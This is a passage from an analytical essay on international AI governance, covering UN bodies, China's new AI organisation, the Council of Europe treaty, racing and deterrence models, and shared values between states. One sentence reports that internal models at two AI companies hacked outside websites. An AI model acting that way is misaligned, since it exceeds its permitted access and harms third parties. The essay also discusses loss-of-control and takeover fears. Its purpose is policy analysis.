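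States are already competing over AI standards. A state-backed Chinese academy leads work on AI evaluation at the ITU, and Tech Policy Press' *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI* argues that China has recognised that governance happens in standards bodies when treaties are out of reach. Arnaud Taddei, a strategist at the American company Broadcom who chairs an ITU group on cybersecurity, complained that Western executives no longer know what the ITU is. Every member formally has the same right to send engineers to these meetings, but a country that sends 50 will write more of the text than one that sends none. The United States could compete if it chose to, but a small African country might struggle to pay for the flights.

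### What the existing AI bodies can decide

Several bodies already offer universal or at least open membership for AI. None can command a state that disagrees.

| Body | Who takes part | What it produces | A state that disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 independent experts | An annual assessment | Can ignore it |
| UN Global Dialogue | All UN members, with companies and civil society | Discussion and a summary by the co-chairs | Can ignore it |
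| World AI Cooperation Organization | 38 founding members | Cooperation, training and common principles | Can stay out |
| Council of Europe convention | Council members and other states that join | Legal duties on the use of AI | Need not ratify |
| Autonomous weapons talks | 128 states | Possibly a new agreement, by consensus | Can block it |

The UN General Assembly created the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue by consensus in August 2025. According to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026), the panel's 40 members completed their first report in three months and presented it in Geneva in July 2026. Their mandate is to be relevant to policy without prescribing any. Even so, a shared assessment might bring American and Chinese estimates of the danger closer together if both governments believed it. The General Assembly appointed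 the panel's members over American objections, which makes the US government less likely to believe their assessment.

The Dialogue meets once a year for up to two days. Its purpose, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, is to ensure that governance reflects the priorities of all nations, "not just the most ...". The first meeting, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, was far larger than any AI club. EJIL: Talk! puts attendance at more than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states, while CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* gives more than 3,000 people and delegations from 163 countries.

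The co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published an 18-page summary on 8 September. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas in which they saw agreement emerging:

- AI holds great promise for development, but governments must weigh its opportunities against its risks and help countries build real capacity.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills determine which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI.
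- Respect for human rights, and especially the protection of children, matters throughout the life of an AI system.
- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

Probably no government would have to change anything it does to agree with this list. The list is also the co-chairs' own account, which governments did not negotiate line by line. The summary makes agreement on the third point seem firmer than it was at the meeting. EJIL: Talk! found no reference to human rights in the statement of the Group of 77 and China, the UN's main bloc of developing countries, while the EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI grounded in human rights law.

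The next Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, and its co-chairs are supposed to work towards common understandings on priority areas. According to a United Nations transcript, Costa Rica has proposed starting with "minimal viable interoperability", which would mean shared terms, comparable classes of risk, consistent documentation, compatible incident reports and tests in several languages. Mutual recognition of testing and certification would come later. A universal body is well suited to this agenda because nearly everything on it is a coordination problem.

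### China's organisation and Europe's convention

The World AI Cooperation Organization has more of the structure of a permanent institution. Of the 29 countries that signed its founding agreement in July 2026, 12 were Asian and 10 were African (Stan, 2026, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*). Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela, Serbia, Belarus and Russia also signed. Nine more countries joined within a month. The total was still 38 in November, when China became the first member to ratify the agreement (曹 and 孙, 2026, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*). A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said at the time that the organisation would focus on practical cooperation and on building capacity in the Global South.

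Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes the new body as an independent intergovernmental organisation that aims to promote cooperation and keep AI beneficial, safe and fair, but mentions no power to inspect or overrule members. Analysts disagree about what China wants from it. In CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance*, Veronika Blablová warns that Serbia has lent early legitimacy to a body built to normalise Beijing's alternative to rights-based governance, though she finds China's bid for leadership more aspirational than effective so far. Another contributor thinks it may be a mistake to see the organisation mainly as a norm-setter, because governance is only one of its pillars and Chinese officials talk more about development.

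The organisation is open to all states in principle, but its 38 members make up about a fifth of the UN's membership. Because it is based in Shanghai and the United States is not a member, it may come to resemble the China-led club that the US government sees it as. That matters little if its main work is training engineers in poorer countries, but if it begins to write technical standards, Krasner's question about who moves first will apply to it too.

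The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, produced the only legally binding AI treaty discussed here. The convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law opened for signature in September 2024. Marija Pejčinović Burić, then the Council's Secretary General, said it had "a potentially global reach", according to JURIST's *Council of Europe opens world’s first global AI treaty for signature* (2024). The United States, Japan and nine other non-members helped to negotiate it, and the United States signed on the first day. The treaty takes effect after five ratifications, at least three by Council members. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) accompanied a proposal that the EU should join.

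The convention is less open than its description suggests, because a country that was not part of the negotiations, such as China, can join only if every existing party agrees to invite it. It also imposes few duties on frontier developers, so a state could comply fully and still race to build a more powerful model. It does not cover national defence, it lets states exempt activities that protect their national security, and it leaves out most research on systems that are not yet in use. Its firmest duties apply to public authorities and those acting for them, while each government chooses how to address the risks from other companies.

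### One forum or many

By 2026 a foreign ministry following AI diplomacy had to keep up with all of these bodies, along with the G7, the OECD and a series of summits. Some writers think having so many bodies is an advantage. The Carnegie Endowment expected a regime complex to emerge and gave three reasons why it would suit AI. First, scientific assessment, wider access and military restraint are different jobs that call for different institutions. Second, membership can vary with the issue, so that the whole world discusses access while a few capable states discuss weapons. Third, governments can make progress through informal commitments where a treaty would take years or never be agreed.

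In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) go further and call efforts to consolidate AI governance premature. Nobody knows which approach will work, so they would let many forums try, accept that some will fail, and learn from the results. Duplication protects against failure at any one point, as it does on the internet, which has no central governing body.

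The comparison with the internet is apt, but it supports common standards as much as it supports many forums. Thousands of separate networks can form one internet because they all use the same basic protocol. AI forums could work together similarly if they shared terms, risk classes and incident report formats, roughly as Costa Rica proposes. EJIL: Talk! describes the Dialogue as a place where different approaches can meet and, where appropriate, become interoperable without being replaced.

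Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp describe the drawbacks of splitting AI governance among many bodies in "Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?" (2020). One central body has more political weight than several weak ones. It is also cheaper to take part in, which matters to countries that cannot staff a dozen negotiations. With many forums, a government that dislikes a rule in one can go "forum shopping" for a weaker rule in another, and nobody ensures that the rules are consistent.

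Cihon and colleagues did not call for immediate centralisation, because they thought that locking in a bad central institution might be worse than fragmentation, although a well-designed one could be beneficial. Central bodies can be slow, and hard to reform if their design is wrong. Trade talks, for example, took about seven months among 23 countries in 1947, but over seven years among more than 120 in the Uruguay Round. A central body must also choose between strict rules that few states will accept and loose rules that most will.

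Later events give some support to their worry about rivalry, which the Carnegie Endowment shared. In the summer of 2026 the US State Department drafted a letter warning the 35 signatories of its AI opportunity statement against "duplicative initiatives". The letter named neither China nor its organisation, and The Next Web reported in August that Washington had not yet sent it. Kazakhstan belongs both to China's organisation and to Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain club, so it can take chips from one side and training from the other. If each superpower makes membership of its own group conditional on leaving the other's, countries like Kazakhstan will lose that choice and the forums will become blocs.

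The strongest reason for keeping one universal forum is therefore that it gives members of both groups somewhere to meet, which it can do without replacing the other forums.

### The lowest common denominator

The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) supports the Dialogue but admits that including every state, which gives it legitimacy, also makes agreement harder. If every state has to agree, the result tends to be whatever the least willing state will accept.

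The talks on autonomous weapons are the clearest test. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties include the United States, Russia and China and decide by consensus. In September 2026 a group of government experts finished three years of work with a report. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) called it significantly watered down, although a record number of states supported negotiations on binding rules. In November the full membership met for a week in Geneva. Farge's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026) reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. Some formal meetings were cancelled because of Russia's procedural objections, and the negotiators finished after four in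 the morning.

After 13 years of discussion, the parties agreed to develop new rules by 2028 but left open whether the rules would be binding. The Swiss chair called this a significant achievement. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) treated it as an extension of the discussions, and noted that the text refers to "elaborating" a possible accord. Both descriptions are fair, because the parties now have a mandate and a deadline for writing a text, but any one of them can still keep it from having much substance.

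Some observers of the Geneva talks suggest states that want more could leave the consensus process. Governments did this after the same convention failed to ban anti-personnel landmines in 1996. Canada invited willing governments to negotiate elsewhere, and they had a treaty within about 14 months. More than 160 states joined it, and it changed the behaviour of many countries. The United States, Russia and China did not join, and Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since withdrawn, citing the threat from Russia.

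Aviation's procedure offers another way to avoid a veto, because a state that objects can exempt itself without stopping everyone else. The World Health Organization's health regulations work similarly. When the United States rejected amendments to them in July 2025, the amendments still took effect for most other members that September. A similar procedure for AI would prevent one government from vetoing a common format for incident reports, but it would not help with a limit on military use or training, because the governments whose restraint matters most are also the most likely to opt out.

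The United States objects to more than particular rules. When the UN launched the Dialogue in September 2025, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* reports that only the United States pushed back, and that it was sceptical even of voluntary compacts. Trump's speech in Shenzhen in November 2026 suggests that the US position has not softened.

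The criticism about centralised control does not fit the UN's present bodies, because a two-day meeting and an expert report do not give the UN control over anything. The United States had even let the resolution that created these bodies pass by consensus a month earlier. American officials may be thinking of a later stage, in which a harmless forum acquires a secretariat, then standards, then some means of enforcing them. Supporters of universal membership can correctly answer that every step would need the consent of the states it bound, but this also means that the process cannot restrain the United States until an American government wants it to.

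In the meantime, other countries could still affect what American companies do. If most of the world required models to pass a common safety test before sale, developers would have to pass it to sell there, whatever the US government thought. This would work like the Brussels effect, but with more countries involved. It would still not cover models that companies keep for their own research.

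## The case that no rules will be agreed in advance

A universal forum, a club and a deal between two superpowers would all need the leading AI powers to want some limit enough to make sacrifices for it. Sceptics doubt that they will, at least until something has gone badly wrong. If the sceptics are right, it hardly matters whether two states or 193 negotiate. They base their case partly on an old theory about rivalry and partly on their reading of recent politics. Some writers add that states could restrain one another with threats, without formal rules.

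### When a rival's gain counts as a loss

In "Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation" (1988), the political scientist Joseph Grieco argued that states care who gains more from a deal, because today's partner may use its gains to threaten them later. Writers such as Axelrod and Keohane had assumed that states care only about their own gains. If Grieco is right, a state might refuse a deal that would leave it better off. John Mearsheimer made this part of a broader attack in "The False Promise of International Institutions" (1994), arguing that institutions mostly reflect the balance of power among states and do little by themselves to keep the peace.

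The prisoner's dilemma shows how much difference this makes. In the earlier table, each state got 3 if both restrained themselves and 2 if both raced. If only one raced, it got 4 and the other got 1. Suppose each state now values an outcome at its own payoff minus its rival's.

| | B restrains itself | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains itself | 0, 0 | −3, 3 |
| A races | 3, −3 | 0, 0 |

If each state cares only about the gap between them, mutual restraint is worth no more than mutual racing, so neither side gains from a treaty. They are in a pure contest, where one can do better only if the other does worse. The same assumption turns the assurance problem into this kind of contest too, which shows how extreme it is. Such a state would not care whether both countries prospered or both were ruined.

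Real governments presumably fall somewhere in between. Suppose a state counts each point for its rival as a loss of *r* points, where *r* is between 0 and 1. Cheating on a restrained rival is then worth 4 − *r*, mutual restraint 3 − 3*r* and mutual racing 2 − 2*r*. Putting these into the earlier condition for a self-enforcing agreement gives

δ ≥ (1 + 2*r*)/(2 + *r*).

| Loss counted for each point the rival gains (*r*) | Lowest weight on the next round (δ) at which the agreement holds |
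|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.67 |
| 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 0.75 | 0.91 |
| 1 | None |

Rivalry also weakens the argument that a race to superintelligence is an assurance problem. In the assurance table, a state whose rival holds back gets 4 for restraint and 3 for racing. If each state cares about relative gains, and so subtracts *r* times its rival's payoff from its own, these become 4 − 4*r* and 3 − *r*. Racing is then better once *r* passes one third, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Two governments that both feared the technology could still be unable to trust each other if they cared enough about who was ahead.

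Snidal replied in "Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation" (1991) that the effect is strongest between two states and fades quickly as their number grows. Suppose two states make a deal that gives each of them one point. If there are no other states, neither gets ahead. If there are ten equally important states, each partner gains one point while the other nine gain an average of 1/9, which puts it about 0.89 ahead. Even states that care only about rank then have a reason to cooperate.

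This offers little reassurance about a deal between Washington and Beijing, because each worries far more about the other than about anyone else. If China accounted for nine-tenths of American concern, the United States would come out only 0.1 points ahead under the same deal, and would fall behind if China gained 1.2 points instead of 1. A joint pause in training could be even harder to accept, because other countries would catch up with both.

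Some American advice follows Grieco's logic closely. Atkinson (2026), in *Trump Should Judge Every Deal With China by One Question*, proposes judging each deal by whether it strengthens or weakens China's "national power industries", especially relative to the United States. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expect China, for its part, to refuse any slowdown that would leave it permanently in second place.

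The two governments' behaviour in 2026 also fits the theory fairly well. They worked on tariff cuts for about $30 billion of goods, mostly things like farm products and holiday decorations, ABC News reported. Neither government has much reason to fear what the other will do with such goods. But in the week of the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres, according to Reuters.

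### Terms that no leading power would accept

Anton Leicht, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, reaches a similar conclusion from present politics. In his 2025 essay *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, he thinks no arrangement would satisfy every government, because no major AI power has an incentive to propose terms that the others could accept. He complains that advocates treat a treaty as a design problem, as if they only had to find the right arrangement.

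The United States, he argues, needs little from other countries on AI. It could use its own laws to change how American companies develop or sell their models, and it can bargain bilaterally for any foreign factories, military bases or intelligence it wants. China could lead a process of its own, but other countries would hesitate to follow for fear of losing American chips and models. Under global rules, both powers would have to let outsiders near secrets they increasingly guard, such as model weights and training methods. Middle powers have too little leverage to force an agreement, and the two leading powers may suspect them of using safety talks to catch up.

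Chatham House, the London think tank, makes much the same argument and adds that governments depend on the companies they would have to restrain. The European Union allocated about €1 billion to implement and enforce its AI Act, while OpenAI's chief executive has projected that a single future training run could cost $100 billion. A government that relies on companies' own reports about their models would struggle to negotiate limits on those models, let alone show a foreign government that it was enforcing the limits.

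Agreement is harder because governments disagree about how important AI is, and each is likely to change its mind several times before a treaty is ready. Leicht's example is the AI Act, which began as a technical law on a minor subject. When AI became politically important, ministers and heads of government took over from their officials and reopened compromises the officials had reached, and the law nearly failed. International talks that began with deepfakes or jobs could go the same way if the participants later decided that the real subject was military power.

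Leicht's claim about American self-sufficiency is weakest for limits on training. A law that slowed only American companies would give Chinese companies time to catch up, so a president who wanted to slow down would need something from Beijing. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), which followed calls for slower development from several AI companies' leaders in September 2026, Leicht said the companies would first have to agree on what "paced" development means and how to check it. The government would then have to turn their standard into law and eventually take it abroad. But Trump had indicated that he was not interested, and China's foreign ministry dismissed the calls as "fearmongering".

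Rivals have sometimes agreed rules in advance. In the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to put nuclear weapons in orbit before either had stationed any there. In 1995 governments banned lasers designed to blind soldiers before armies had used them widely. Sceptics can answer that neither weapon was worth much to the countries that gave it up. Missiles on the ground could already reach their targets, and armies had many other ways to disable people. More capable AI, by contrast, could be useful in almost every part of an economy and an army.

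### Agreement after a shock

Leicht thinks international rules may eventually be possible, but expects them to be narrow, transactional and reactive, with governments agreeing once an event has aligned their interests. That event could be a serious cyberattack, the spread of dangerous systems to a rogue state, a race that its leaders can no longer sustain, or economic disruption that drives large numbers of people across borders. Governments might make many small agreements of this kind without ever making one on AI as a whole.

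Leicht opens with the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. Britain, the United States and Japan had kept building warships after the First World War despite the obvious expense. They stopped only when Britain could no longer afford the race and the United States had little need for more naval power. His closest model for AI is the 2015 deal on Iran's nuclear programme, which dealt with one danger from one country and had the support of the United States, China and Russia. It worked for a time, but the United States left it in 2018.

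Governments that write rules in a crisis may write them badly. Leicht cites the Treaty of Versailles as a warning, because its negotiators sidelined expert advice when the public wanted Germany punished. He therefore advises researchers to keep short proposals "in the drawer", written in the language of whichever ministry would use them and designed so that leaders can adopt one part without the rest. He also wants governments that often mediate, such as Switzerland and Qatar, to understand AI before a crisis begins.

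This advice is useful even to people who reject his forecast. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues could already serve as a proposal kept ready for later use, although its council, chip inspections and research bans depend on one another more than he would like. A government could still adopt only the plan for tracking chips.

But waiting for a shock makes sense only if the first disaster leaves governments able to respond. They could respond after a cyberattack on hospitals, but not after the loss of control that Yudkowsky and Soares fear, and perhaps not after a rival gained a permanent lead. A smaller shock could also speed up the race, as Hiroshima sped up Soviet work on the bomb. The case for waiting is therefore strongest for misuse and accidents, and weakest for loss of control, the danger that makes people want a limit on training.

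### What a race without rules might look like

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models what competitors do when no agreement restrains them. Several teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

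A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 after any disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI succeeds, where *e* stands for "enmity". At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, so the model includes a version of the fear behind relative gains. When µ is high, skill matters more to winning than risk-taking does.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth *se* more to it than watching a rival win, so the cut brings an expected gain of ε*se*/µ. It also adds a risk of ε in the cases the team would have won anyway, which are one in *n* if there are *n* teams. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

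*se*/µ = 1/*n*, or *s* = µ/(*en*).

If this comes to more than 1, they take every precaution. When enmity and µ are both 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half if there are two teams and one fifth if there are five. When µ is 2, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give the following chances of disaster.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 1 | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 |
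|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

More teams usually mean more danger, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and adding teams makes a weak team less likely to win. Two competitors are generally the safest number in the race, but Snidal's result implies that concerns about relative gains are hardest to overcome when there are only two.

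In the race model, the danger is also greater when every team knows where the others stand. The leader then takes only as much care as its lead allows, so it takes less care when the race is close. Inspectors who revealed that China was just behind the United States might therefore make both countries less cautious. Fudenberg and Koh reached a seemingly opposite result, that secrecy makes restraint harder, because the firms in their model can slow down and respond to each other over time. The teams in the race model choose a level of safety and cannot agree to stop.

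For the same reason, the model shows that ordinary caution is a poor substitute for agreement when rivals are close, not that agreement is impossible. Armstrong and colleagues suggest joint projects, shared discoveries and agreements as ways to make the race safer. In the table, halving the enmity cuts the risk in every case where the risk was above zero.

### Deterrence in place of rules

In "Superintelligence Strategy" (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that fear of sabotage could restrain states that do not trust each other. They expect no great power to allow a rival to build a superintelligence, because the rival might dominate everyone else or lose control of the system. Other states would try to disable the project, first through covert interference and, if that failed, through open cyberattacks and strikes on data centres. If every government expects this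 response, none should try to build a superintelligence.

They call this situation mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stalemate in which each side could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. Under MAIM, however, a state threatens to stop a rival's AI project before it succeeds, rather than to retaliate after an attack. The main example of a red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without people.

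Critics doubt that anyone could tell when a rival had crossed that line. In *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who also worked on the draft agreement, notes that AI takes over research gradually. A state could approach full automation in steps each too small to justify an attack. Hendrycks and his co-authors say that the threat of sabotage would help states demand inspections. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to punish something it needs inspections to see.

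Jason Ross Arnold makes a related criticism in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Satellites can find data centres but not better algorithms, and DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials. A government might miss a real breakthrough or attack a harmless project. Suppose, for illustration, that 5 per cent of large projects are bids for dominance, and that spies flag 90 per cent of those but also 10 per cent of the rest. Out of 1,000 projects, they would flag 45 real bids and 95 harmless ones, so about two in three alarms would be false. A state that feared being attacked by mistake would have a reason to strike first.

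It is also unclear how much the threat of sabotage would deter states. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, observe that a state that stops its project loses it, much as it would if a rival sabotaged it. Suppose success is worth 100 points, stopping or being sabotaged is worth 0, and sabotage works nine times in ten. Continuing is then worth 10 points on average, so the state continues. Deterring it would require each successful attack to also do more than about 11 points of damage to something else the state values. Abecassis reports that in exercises where people played the American and Chinese governments, sabotage often slowed both sides but had not yet stopped either.

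The other worry is escalation. *Against racing to AGI*, which is fairly sympathetic to deterrence, warns that if developers learned to protect their projects from cyberattacks and other sabotage, only missile strikes would remain as a threat. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, add that a victim might not know who had attacked it.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja (2025) answer several of these critics. They say that MAIM does not require a victim to identify its attacker, because the risk of sabotage is a deterrent no matter who carries it out. They expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. They also argue that red lines can be vague. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how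 destructive, and nobody has yet taken down the US power grid. They think the race itself creates the danger of escalation, and that clear warnings and graduated responses would reduce it.

The answer on attribution is convincing, but the one on red lines is less so. Governments might argue for months over whether a laboratory had automated its research, whereas everyone would notice if the power grid failed. The answer on escalation compares MAIM with a race in which states threaten each other without any plan. MAIM may well be better than such a race, but that does not show it is better than an agreement.

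MAIM also needs some agreement between states. Hendrycks and Khoja say minimal versions require no new treaty, but more stable ones include verification, enforcement and talks about red lines. They describe deterrence as a path towards cooperation. To settle all of this, governments would have to do much of the bargaining that sceptics think they can't do.

Analysts at RAND, the American research organisation, have proposed ways to reduce the fear that drives both the race and the sabotage. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) suggest making the AI ecosystem more resilient. A state that expects to survive a rival's breakthrough has less reason to attack first. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes combining resilience with mutual restraint and assurances. A country can start building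 resilience without anyone else's consent, which is an advantage if the sceptics are right about treaties.

### Do the steps of 2026 count against the sceptics?

In 2026, the United States and China agreed on an incident channel, a dialogue and a loose understanding about military decisions, none of which followed a catastrophe. Leicht describes likely agreements as narrow, transactional and reactive, so one way to judge whether these count against him is to check whether they fit that description.

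The results were narrow. Days before the September summit, Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, judged a sweeping agreement to slow AI unlikely but saw an opening for cooperation on the most dangerous risks. Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety*, expected little agreement. Both forecasts held up. The summit was also transactional, producing a two-month extension of the trade truce and a Chinese commitment to buy American coal, but there is no sign that either side gave up anything on AI in return.

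It is harder to say whether the steps were reactive. In May, MacCarthy and Schonander argued in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (2026) that security worries over Anthropic's Claude Mythos model, which the company had released only to a limited group, showed it was time for official talks. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that internal models had hacked outside websites, according to the Center for American Progress. The incident channel followed two months later. That order of events fits Leicht's argument, but American and Chinese officials had first discussed AI in 2024, before any of these scares.

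The September agreement fits one part of his forecast less well. He imagined leaders settling matters in last-minute crisis meetings, with officials in the background, but the agreement set a date for a further dialogue and left much of the work to officials. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that this suggested an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized".

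His central claim still holds, because neither country has accepted a burdensome limit on its AI. But the lack of a bigger deal doesn't prove that one was impossible. Prescott (2026), in *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety*, blames Washington, Beijing and the AI industry for choosing ceremony over action at the September summit, which assumes they could have chosen otherwise. Some sceptics give advice that would help their forecasts come true. McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, says Beijing will not negotiate in good faith on AI safety and recommends a narrow dialogue with maximum pressure on export controls. R Street's *AI Dialogue with China* supports talks but urges American negotiators not to accept binding commitments under any circumstances. If Washington follows that advice, the lack of binding rules will be little evidence of what Beijing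 would have accepted.

The theory may also be too hard to disprove. AI companies now report incidents so often that almost any future agreement will follow one, and a sceptic could call every such agreement reactive. A fairer test would be whether the two governments accept a limit that puts them both at some disadvantage before any disaster has forced them to. A written version of the Shenzhen understanding could pass this test if it required a person to approve each strike, which would make both armies slower in a war.

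## Do states need shared values?

If Washington and Beijing did agree in writing that a person must approve each strike, they would probably have different reasons. An American official might talk about a soldier's moral responsibility, and a Chinese official about keeping the army under the Communist Party's command. Whether such differences matter depends on what people mean when they say that states need shared values. They could mean any of four things:

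- a shared creed, meaning the same view of how people should live and what makes a government legitimate
- shared principles, meaning the same commitments on paper, such as fairness or transparency
- a shared fear, meaning the same reading of what AI could do and how likely that is
- shared ground rules for dealing with other states, above all that governments keep the promises they make

### Order without a common creed

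In *The Anarchical Society* (1977), the political scientist Hedley Bull argued that sovereign states can form a society as well as a system. They form a system if each has to take account of what the others do, and a society if they also accept common rules for dealing with one another and take part in common institutions such as diplomacy and international law. Bull thought every society has to secure three things to some degree: safety from violence, the keeping of promises, and stable possession of property. Governments can want all three from each other even if they strongly oppose each other's politics.

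Bull thought culture mattered. He observed that earlier societies of states, such as those of ancient Greece and Christian Europe, had rested on a common culture, and he worried that the worldwide one rested on something much thinner. Later writers in his tradition split over how much states can agree on. Pluralists, such as Robert Jackson, think states can agree on little beyond rules for coexistence. Solidarists, such as Nicholas Wheeler, think they can also agree to uphold justice inside countries, for example by intervening to stop a massacre.

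Most AI rules that the United States and China might discuss are pluralist, because they concern what states do to each other. The Council of Europe's AI convention is closer to solidarism, because it concerns how governments treat people at home. A one-party state could accept pluralist rules without changing how it governs, but would find solidarist rules much harder to accept.

Past cases suggest that shared values are neither necessary nor sufficient for states to cooperate. The Soviet Union proposed a campaign to eradicate smallpox in 1958 and supplied much of the vaccine, and an American doctor led the main effort. The World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980. The United States and the Soviet Union also signed treaties limiting their nuclear weapons. China and the Soviet Union fought each other on their border in 1969, although both were communist states.

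Statistical studies are less encouraging about pairs like the United States and China. In "Domestic Political Institutions, Credible Commitments, and International Cooperation" (1999), the political scientist Brett Ashley Leeds found that two democracies cooperated more readily than other pairs, and that two autocracies cooperated more readily than a democracy paired with an autocracy. She attributed these differences to institutions rather than beliefs. Voters can punish a democratic leader who breaks a promise, while an autocrat can adjust policy easily, and a mixed pair shares neither advantage.

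Leeds also found, in "Alliance Reliability in Times of War" (2003), that governments were more likely to break their promises to allies if their power or political institutions had changed since they signed. Alliances are between friends, so this evidence is only loosely relevant to a treaty between rivals. States with similar governments also tend to have similar interests, so it is hard to tell how much the similarity itself contributes.

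Different values can still do harm indirectly, by making a rival's success more frightening. A government that thinks a world led by the other side would be intolerable will count the other side's gains as its own losses. Two governments that do this to some degree can still keep a treaty, as the earlier calculation of relative gains showed, but they need to be more patient or to catch cheating sooner.

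### Agreeing without agreeing why

The philosopher John Rawls argued that people with incompatible religions and moral views could live under one constitution through an "overlapping consensus", in which each group supports the same political principles for its own reasons. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) applies the idea to AI. People would have to agree only on principles for AI, and could do so for different religious or philosophical reasons.

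Rawls contrasted agreement on shared principles with a *modus vivendi*, a truce that each side keeps only while the balance of power makes it worthwhile. His example was the toleration between Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century, when each side would have imposed its faith if it could. An agreement between the United States and China would probably begin as such a truce. Rawls thought that a truce could grow into a firmer agreement as people got used to its benefits, but he was writing about citizens of one country, who share courts and a police force.

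The legal scholar Cass Sunstein noted in "Incompletely Theorized Agreements" (1995) that judges often agree on how to decide a case without agreeing on a theory that would justify the decision. People can likewise agree to protect an endangered species when some value nature in itself and others hope to find a medicine in it. Rawls looked for agreement on general principles, but Sunstein thought people with deep differences could often do better by settling particulars.

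Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, applied Sunstein's idea to AI policy. They were writing about researchers rather than states, with one group worried about present harms and the other about more advanced systems. But one of their examples, limits on military uses of AI, is also a matter for diplomats. They warned that the parties to such an agreement can settle on vague phrases like "responsible AI development", which commit nobody to anything and leave the real disagreement undiscussed.

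They also stated the best objection to thin agreements, which is that such agreements can be brittle. People who agree on a rule but not its purpose may not know where their agreement stops until a case arises that the text does not cover. Suppose the two governments promise to warn each other about dangerous AI capabilities, and a new model proves exceptionally good at organising protests. Beijing might call that an emergency, while Washington might call it free speech. Without a shared purpose, they would have no common answer to what the rule was for.

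Different ideas about spying may have undermined an agreement on hacking. In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets online to help its companies, but the agreement did not cover ordinary spying. American officials had long treated commercial theft and spying as separate matters. The distinction meant less in China, where the state owns many of the largest companies. Security firms saw fewer Chinese intrusions for a time, but in 2018 a senior American official accused China of breaking the deal. By then the two countries were in a trade war, so the different ideas about spying may not have been the main cause.

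The objection is stronger for a technology that changes quickly, because unforeseen cases come up more often. Suppose, for illustration, that one comes up in half of all years, that the parties settle half of these cases, and that the agreement ends if they fail to settle one. The agreement then has a 75 per cent chance of surviving each year, and about a 6 per cent chance of surviving ten. If shared values helped the parties settle nine cases in ten, the ten-year chance would rise to about 60 per cent. A narrower agreement would have the same chance if unforeseen cases came up in only one year in ten, even if the parties still settled only half of them.

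Careful drafting can partly substitute for shared values. A limit on the number of operations in a training run leaves less to argue about than a ban on "harmful" AI. Governments can also agree in advance on who will meet, and how soon, when a new case comes up. Neither measure is a full substitute. Even a numerical limit needs revising as training becomes more efficient, and each revision reopens the question of what the limit is for.

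### What common principles are worth

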